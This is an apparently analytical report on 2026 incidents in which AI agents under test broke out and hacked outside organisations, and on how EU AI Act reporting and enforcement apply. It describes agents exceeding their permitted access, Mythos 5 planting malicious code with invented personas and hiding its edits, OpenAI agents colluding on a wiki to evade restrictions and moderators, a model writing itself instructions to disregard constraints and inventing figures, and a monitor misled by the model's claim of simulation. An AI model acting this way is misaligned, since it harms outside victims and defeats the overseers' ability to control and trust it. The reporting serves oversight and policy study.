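Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement to CNN, a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

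Meta has acknowledged that the model exploited a security weakness but has said little else about the damage. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective but does not appear to have published one.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but the case became public only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said in a statement that the model had thought the three websites were within the scope of its test, and that it stopped in each case when it realised it had reached real companies (*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information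 (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

Adkins' account may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it the way they can check Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, for which the company released the transcript. Anthropic's first explanation was replaced after six weeks.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet for months. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google first learned of the break-ins then, it said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, although Adkins said Google had made sure the three companies knew. Anthropic went public six days after identifying its first three cases.

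### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. The developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 122 runs of one exercise across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took actions that the test did not permit against real people or organisations.

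Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 made by Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models made 44 runs in total, with no such incident.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

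AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. The institute briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But AISI had nobody watching the tests as they ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring three days after the behaviour began.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they were not allowed to do online, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

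Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation to study the model's behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

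This matters for any regulator that relies on test results, because a company could dismiss a bad result by pointing out that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

### What the rules require of testing

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the most capable models, including through adversarial testing, but does not mention outside experts. Annex XI, which lists the documents a provider must keep, refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a company that tests only with its own staff can still complete the required documentation. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble also leaves the choice open.

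The requirement Virkkunen described comes instead from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and to lighter evaluations at set points during development. The evaluations must be good enough to reveal the model's full capabilities, and should include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk.

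A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already passed the full process. The second is when the signatory looks for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

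Both exceptions are reasonable, but the first depends on the company's own comparison of two models, which can miss whatever the underlying tests missed. Anthropic's experience suggests caution, because its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed.

After launch, signatories must monitor their models and give some independent evaluators free access to them. They must also update a model's report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Examples include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving a similar model from another company. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months regardless.

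Virkkunen's claim is therefore accurate for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed the Code. The Act requires Meta, which did not sign, to assess risks, but using outside experts is only one way to do so. The AI Office could still argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes outside experts, and Meta would be taking a risk if it assumed otherwise.

### Whether those rules fit the incidents

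The developers were doing broadly what Article 55 requires when their models broke out. A company cannot find out how dangerous a model is at hacking without letting it hack something, and a test with the filters on would measure the filters as much as the model. The duty to test therefore creates its own danger, and Article 55 has no rule on how to contain a test. The Commission could derive one from the duty to mitigate risks that arise during development, unless the exemption for testing prevents it.

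The Code's wording on outside evaluators offers a little more, because it requires them to have appropriate information security. This condition seems meant to protect the developer's secrets, but a regulator could reasonably extend it to containing the model. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That would be a good minimum standard for anyone who tests under the Code.

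Outside experts also introduce a risk that Virkkunen's argument leaves out. Few firms can build a convincing hacking exercise, so several developers hired the same one, and one recurring fault exposed strangers to models from three companies. If each developer had tested alone, one mistake would probably have affected only one of them. Developers should keep using contractors but vet them better. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

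The rules fit these incidents worst on monitoring. The Code's most detailed monitoring provisions concern models already on the market, whereas these incidents called for monitoring during tests. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and Google's probably went unnoticed for about two. Monitoring can also fail when it relies on what a model writes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. Anthropic's live blocking system reliably caught the same behaviour.

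The duty to reassess looks more useful. It applies even after near misses, regardless of how much damage a break-in did, and one company's incident can require another to reassess a similar model. In its September assessment, Anthropic reran the failures, tested newer models for them and added the missing scenario to its standard tests, which is roughly what such a review should include. Google may have sent the AI Office something comparable, but the public would not necessarily know because these reports are mostly confidential.

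### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have since gone further than the Code. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

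OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address a weakness in the Code, which brings in outsiders mainly to test a particular model. Someone with an employee's access may see a badly designed test before it runs or hear about a model that the company never intends to sell. Outsiders also learn more from a published report than from one that goes only to the AI Office.

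The arrangement is weaker than bank examination, however, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and set the terms. In its separate investigation of the Anthropic incidents, for example, METR has wide access to transcripts, and employees may share confidential information with it, but the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as it needs, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. A company under more pressure might be less generous, and neither Article 55 nor the Code requires it to let assessors work inside it permanently.

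Delay is a bigger problem than redaction. A report that omits a trade secret can still be a useful warning, but a warning about a model that is already running becomes less useful with each week of delay. The AI Office could reduce the delay by asking signatories to send it the assessors' unredacted findings immediately.

METR now works inside both companies and is also investigating the incidents at Anthropic. It is probably the best-qualified organisation for this work, but if it overlooked something, both companies might overlook it too.

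### Who discovered the incidents

| Incident | Who found it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude cases | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Probably Irregular, late July | The Information, August |
| Gemini, May | Probably Irregular, late July | Wall Street Journal, 18 September |
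| AISI's test | AISI, 28 July | AISI, 4 August |

Most of these discoveries seem to go back to one outsider, Hugging Face, because OpenAI's admission about the break-in there led Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it alerted the other developers at about that time. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, the Meta and Google cases might still be unknown. Anthropic found the January case itself, but only because it was preparing files for an outside investigator.

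No EU body is known to have discovered any of these incidents. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, so it could hardly have used them to uncover the earlier cases. But it had held those powers for nearly seven weeks when a newspaper revealed what Gemini had done in May. AISI was the only public authority to find an incident, and it did so by noticing traffic from its own computers.

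## OpenAI's wiki and RubyGems incidents and the duty to report

Outside researchers uncovered two more incidents at OpenAI that began in May 2026, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In one, agents took over a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. In the other, they reached RubyGems, the public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Both cases raise the question of when the AI Act requires a company to tell the AI Office what its models have done.

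### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old, largely dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers, and visitors can edit its pages. Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, published by Euronews, reported that OpenAI had given its agents read-only access to the site, but they found a web request that let them write to it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the agents posted about 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 invented names.

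The agents shared answers to test tasks, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding from people. Some discussed impersonating the site's moderators or planting code that would run in visitors' browsers.

Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was circumstantial but strong. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, made the story public, and OpenAI confirmed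 it the next day.

Companies could describe the summer's other break-ins as a by-product of hacking tests, but Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki suggested the problem went further. Ars Technica said the agents' work was probably a hacking test too, but at least one of their pages had a title about construction wages, which sounds more like an ordinary research question. If Olejnik is right, better containment of hacking tests would solve only part of the problem.

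DseWiki was probably not the only site. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

### RubyGems

The RubyGems incident did more damage to outsiders, although its details are less certain. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

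OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were carrying out harmless tasks and collecting public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, so it is unclear how much of Ruby Central's trouble the agents caused.

The two incidents overlapped in May but became public only in September. The dates for the wiki up to June come from a timeline by the programmer Willison, who turned the agents' posts into a searchable database.

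- *11 May.* Agents posted test links on the practice page of another wiki.
- *12 May.* RubyGems suspended new registrations.
- *24 May.* Agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- *2 June.* A human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up.
- *16 June.* Activity surged, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- *19 June.* The agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with titles starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last.
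- *4 September.* The researchers and Reuters published their findings on the wiki.
- *5 September.* OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident.
- *7 September.* The Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki.
- *11 September.* Researchers published their account of RubyGems, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement by the next day.
- *18 September.* Euractiv revealed that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems.

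### When OpenAI knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks before 4 September but kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

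Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune, in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had found out about the agents' activity. The researchers saw the activity stop abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the wiki, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company probably knew by early July, about six weeks after the posts began. That person may not have been an executive, and it is even less clear when the leadership learned about RubyGems.

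### What a provider must report

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025):

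- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper found that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn wide criticism from industry. The definition depends mostly on the word "serious", which a company has to interpret while an incident is still unfolding.

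Nolan attributes reporting deadlines of two and 15 days to Article 55, but the article itself gives no number of days for these providers. The deadlines for a first report are in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, and they start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Type of harm | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
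| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code names cybersecurity breaches separately, whereas the Act's definition does not mention them, so the Code is more useful for incidents involving AI agents. Missing one of the Code's deadlines would also be good evidence of "undue delay" under the Act, because the company had agreed to the deadline.

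### Whether the wiki incident was serious

The wiki episode probably wasn't a "serious incident" on a plain reading of the AI Act's definition. Nobody died or fell ill, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. The agents created work for a moderator and cluttered the site, but it would be hard to call this serious harm to property. There is also no obvious breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

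A cybersecurity breach is the closest fit. Reuters reported that the agents tried to tamper with the site itself, which Olejnik called a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this. The agents clearly broke OpenAI's own limits by writing to the site at all, but DseWiki accepts edits from anyone, so posting there was not a break-in, unlike entering Hugging Face's servers. An attempt to plant malicious code would be more serious, but the Code's deadline applies to serious breaches, and there is no sign that any attempt caused lasting damage.

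OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its silence. It said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, where a model fails to follow human intentions, and that the incident resembled cases it had already published. But it had handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident. The company said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

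The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted the distinction, since only the Hugging Face incident had security consequences for a third party. But it pointed out that OpenAI had already signed a reporting standard, the Code. The correction is fair but does not help much here, because the Code's deadlines also depend on harm.

The opposing view is that the behaviour matters regardless of the damage it did. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk read some of the messages and compared the agents to an underground network intent on completing a mission. He thinks large groups of colluding, moderately intelligent agents may be a greater threat than a single superintelligent system. On this view, a regulator should hear about such a group while it is still writing on a forgotten wiki, before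 it causes one of the harms in Article 3.

OpenAI's reading of the definition of a serious incident is better than its critics', though they have the better argument about what the law should require. The Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must assess, yet an actual loss of control is a serious incident under Article 3 only if it leads to a listed harm. Providers therefore have to look for this danger in advance but may not have to file an incident report when it occurs. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring providers to update a model's report after some near misses, but only if the provider judges the near miss serious enough.

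*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that, under the law as a whole, the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be. The simplest remedy would be to make providers report whenever an agent acts on an outsider's system without permission, even if it does no damage. The Code could include this rule without new legislation, but the rule would bind only companies that sign the Code.

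OpenAI could also invoke the testing exemption if the agents ran on a model it never placed on the market. Neither the company nor the Commission has publicly addressed this in the wiki case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI filed a report on the wiki anyway. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. He would not say when the Commission had received the report.

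No one has explained which obligation OpenAI was fulfilling, either. The company may have decided that the incident could count as serious after all, or it may have filed as a precaution. A precautionary report carries little risk for a company, since the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The date of OpenAI's report would show whether the reporting system had worked. The AI Office knew about the wiki before the public did if OpenAI filed in August, but may have learned about it from Reuters if OpenAI filed on 5 or 6 September. The Commission could have given the date without revealing anything sensitive about the models, and its refusal makes it harder to judge whether companies take the duty to report seriously.

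A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. This conflicts with Regnier's statement, which several outlets carried, so Euractiv was probably mistaken or meant that OpenAI had not reported it before it became public.

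Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because it had reported the Hugging Face break-in, the worst of its known cases. The wiki report complicates this explanation. RubyGems was arguably the more reportable of the two incidents, since a real service had to turn away new users for four days. Even if a software registry counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption would not meet that test because it was reversible. But if the agents uploaded the malicious files or tried to exploit the flaw, the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would fit fairly well. OpenAI's defence depends on its claim that the agents' tasks were harmless, but that claim barely addresses how the agents carried them out.

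The two members of the European Parliament who co-chair its AI working group drew broader conclusions from the wiki incident. Brando Benifei told Euronews that the AI Office should use its new powers "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". Michael McNamara said the Act already gave the Commission the powers it needed, but that the AI Office needed more staff and resources. Their criticism is hard to dismiss, because even a perfectly drafted reporting duty would have produced no report while OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing.

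### Whether the Commission can fine an earlier omission

If OpenAI was required to report to the AI Office in June or July, it broke the law by not doing so. But the Commission would struggle to fine OpenAI for a failure that ended before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, because EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence.

However, a failure to report normally lasts until the company files the report. If OpenAI should have reported an incident in July and still had not done so in September, the Commission could treat the omission as continuing and fine the company for the period from 2 August. EU competition law treats long-running cartels similarly. OpenAI could reply that the breach was complete once a reasonable time for reporting had passed, and so fell entirely before August. The Commission's position seems stronger, since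 the AI Office still needs the information after the deadline, but it would probably have to defend it in court.

The problem may not arise for the wiki incident, because OpenAI's leadership may have learned about it only in August. If OpenAI became aware of it on 20 August, the Code would have required a report by 25 August for a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 4 September, the day Reuters published its story, for serious harm to property. Any delay beyond those dates would fall within the period in which the Commission can impose fines. If employees' knowledge in early July counts as the company's knowledge, both deadlines would have passed before 2 August, and the Commission would need to rely on the argument about continuing omissions.

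OpenAI had still filed nothing about the RubyGems incident nearly seven weeks after the Commission gained its powers. A fine is therefore conceivable if the Commission can show that the incident was serious and that OpenAI knew enough to report it. The Commission could more easily send a formal request for information about what happened in May. A false or incomplete answer would be a new offence, which the Commission could fine without settling what OpenAI's duties were before August.

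### California's narrower duty

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like those at OpenAI. California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

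Most of the incidents listed in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. That category is closer to the wiki incident, where agents exchanged advice on hiding, than anything in the EU's definition. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the wiki agents' behaviour came nowhere near that. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

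The EU therefore has the broader reporting duty, and it learned more from OpenAI than some American lawmakers did. After the Hugging Face break-in, US representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, whereas the Commission eventually received a report on at least one such case.

The White House moved closer to the EU's position in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the president's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for this. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that at the end of November companies were still deciding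 how, when and what to report.

### The framework OpenAI promised

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it promised that within weeks it would publish rules for disclosing misalignment. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. The framework is voluntary and covers disclosure to the public, whereas reports under the AI Act go to the authorities.

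Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected safety incident for the company's safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company then puts the incident on one of three tracks. It has six business days to publish an incident that is ready for disclosure, and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who think the company has wrongly withheld an incident can take it to senior leadership.

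Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that the first six cases all came from unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, including some to disregard its constraints. In another, a model used a login key left exposed online, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Probably none of these would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, so the framework goes further than the law on this point. OpenAI also says it favours disclosure when it is unsure how significant a case is, which is the right default for incidents like the wiki one.

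The weakness is slow disclosure. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, and OpenAI published it 11 months later. The company can also delay details for legal or security reasons, and it generally reserves the slowest track for complex cases that involve third parties. Outsiders most need a warning in those cases, and OpenAI would probably have put both DseWiki and RubyGems on that track.

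## The Commission's information requests to AI companies

The Commission chooses the questions in a request for information, unlike in an incident report, where the company decides what to tell the regulator. A false answer can lead to a fine. Virkkunen was referring to these requests when she told Reuters on 9 October that the Commission was already questioning AI companies, including Chinese ones. As of early December 2026, the requests were the only formal step against providers of general-purpose models that the Commission had publicly confirmed.

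### Briefings in July

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, its officials told reporters they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Foo's Reuters story, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected to hear more and said they might follow up "more formally".

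OpenAI cannot have given the Commission much notice, because it publicly disclosed its agents' link to the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it. Anthropic could have told the Commission about its first three cases up to six days before disclosing them publicly. Neither company could have given a complete account by then. Anthropic found its January case only in August, and OpenAI's leadership may not yet have known about the German-language DseWiki.

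### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand. Virkkunen told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Next Web wrote that the requests were sent on 1 September, probably because of the Commission's public comments that day, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported.

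The reports also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. AFP gave the same number and said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Both reports could give the impression that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they keep their models under control.

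Virkkunen gave Euractiv a narrower account, saying that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. Separately, the AI Office had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also described two strands to Agence Europe, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

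Euractiv's version is the most convincing because it fits both officials' descriptions and what the companies received. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, which sets out the safety duties. Most likely, more than 30 companies received a request and a smaller group had to answer the safety questions. The Commission has not said how large that group was.

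The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the AI Office's informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries lacked detail or were missing. Much of this first wave was therefore an attempt to obtain overdue information, which is a proper use of the Commission's powers but has little to do with rogue AI.

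Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen also cites Agence Europe's report that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contacts with the AI Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a request, but said it was in close contact with both, so they probably had not. If so, the two companies with the best-documented break-ins avoided the first formal safety questions because they were already talking to the Commission.

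This makes sense because the AI Office could put its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic informally, but it may have known very little about a developer that had never replied to it. Virkkunen's remark about Chinese companies is plausible for the same reason, and it fits the spokesman's mention of Asia. But the Commission has not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot confirm her remark or tell whether the Chinese companies were asked about safety or only about copyright.

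### What the August requests covered

Virkkunen described four subjects to Euractiv:

- how developers protect their models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, against theft;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These subjects follow Article 55 and the Code of Practice closely, but they only partly fit the summer's incidents. Better monitoring after release would not have caught agents that were still being tested. Protection against theft mainly concerns intruders, although Virkkunen spoke of preventing "humans or AI" from stealing a model. That wording would cover a model that copies itself off its developer's servers, which would be a serious loss of control.

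She did not mention how companies isolate their tests, though poor isolation was the main technical failure in the break-ins. The Commission has not published the questionnaire, so it may have covered this. It was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found it less simple than the title suggests. He took it as a sign that the AI Office now expected providers to have worked out whether their models carried systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed an EU representative if they needed one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

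### A sharper tone in September

The Commission became more openly critical after OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident. At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

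Regnier also said the AI Act was "fully enforced". This was an exaggeration, because the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply and the Commission had so far only asked model providers questions. At the same briefing, the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. This information would have been useful because the testing exemption's protection for a developer depends largely on whether its model is on the EU market.

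### The questions about the break-ins

By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen gave her Reuters interview and the Scientific Panel held its special meeting on 9 October. She spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October.

The AI Office sent the October requests because it considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks incidents with AI agents. The October requests are therefore better evidence of the Commission's view of the recipients than the August ones. In August it mainly wrote to companies that had not been talking to it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking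 to it for more than two months and it still lacked what it needed.

The European Commission probably sent at least two rounds of questions in the autumn. dpa-AFX had already reported a request by 9 October, when the panel held a special meeting, and the Commission says that the panel has contributed questions "since" that meeting. In November the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information. The panel's questions most likely belong to this later round, though the Commission has not published the date of either round.

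The Commission has named three subjects:

- all instances in which the companies' models breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

A Commission spokesperson gave Rapporteur a fourth, which was reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission has not said which of these questions came from the panel. The question about monitoring most likely did, because the panel discussed monitorability at its special meeting. But this is a guess, and the Commission did not mention that question when it described the panel's contribution.

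The question about containment is well chosen because it does not depend on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the RubyGems incident because the harm was not serious enough, but it could not use that argument to leave the incident out of a list of every breach of containment. It would have to argue that agents allowed to use the internet had not breached containment, which is harder to defend if they also tried to exploit a security flaw.

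Bloomberg's sources said the Commission particularly wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit organisations based in the EU (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A case under Article 55 does not strictly need a European victim, because the article requires companies to manage risks, and a risk can exist before anyone in Europe suffers harm. But the risk has to be at EU level, and a European victim would make that much easier to show. DseWiki, which Cornelißen places in the Austrian city of Graz, is an obvious but minor European case.

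The question about what the companies changed may be the most useful for enforcement. If the replies show that a company was still running poorly isolated tests in September, they would be evidence of a failure that continued after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

### What a company has to answer

The Commission can send a request without suspecting the recipient of a breach, as long as it needs the information to assess compliance. A company could object that a question about an unreleased research model has nothing to do with compliance, because the Act exempts research. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied, but neither they nor the Commission has said whether the companies answered every question or raised this objection.

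A large company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the same maximum as for breaking the safety duties. A false answer may also be easier to prove than poor testing, because the Commission can compare the answer with server logs or internal messages. To show that a company tested its model badly, the Commission has to establish what good testing would have been.

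The consequences of not answering are a little less clear. Euractiv reported that the Commission would first send a second request and that a company would risk a fine only if it still didn't answer. The title "Simple request" also suggests this. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company can be fined for a false answer to a simple request, but it can be fined for not answering only if the Commission has demanded the information by formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request, so the Commission seems to be giving companies an extra chance that the Act does not require.

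Opening proceedings is a separate step from requesting information. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 describes proceedings as the route to a possible decision on a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the regulation, they give the company rights of defence, including access to the Commission's file. The Commission can continue to investigate while proceedings are open and can close them without imposing a fine.

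Several outlets had used the word "investigation" before this. In October, Euronews and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The word is fair in its everyday sense, since the AI Office was trying to find out what had happened. But the office had not opened proceedings against either company, and it was not accusing them of anything by requesting information.

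### The position in early December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc.

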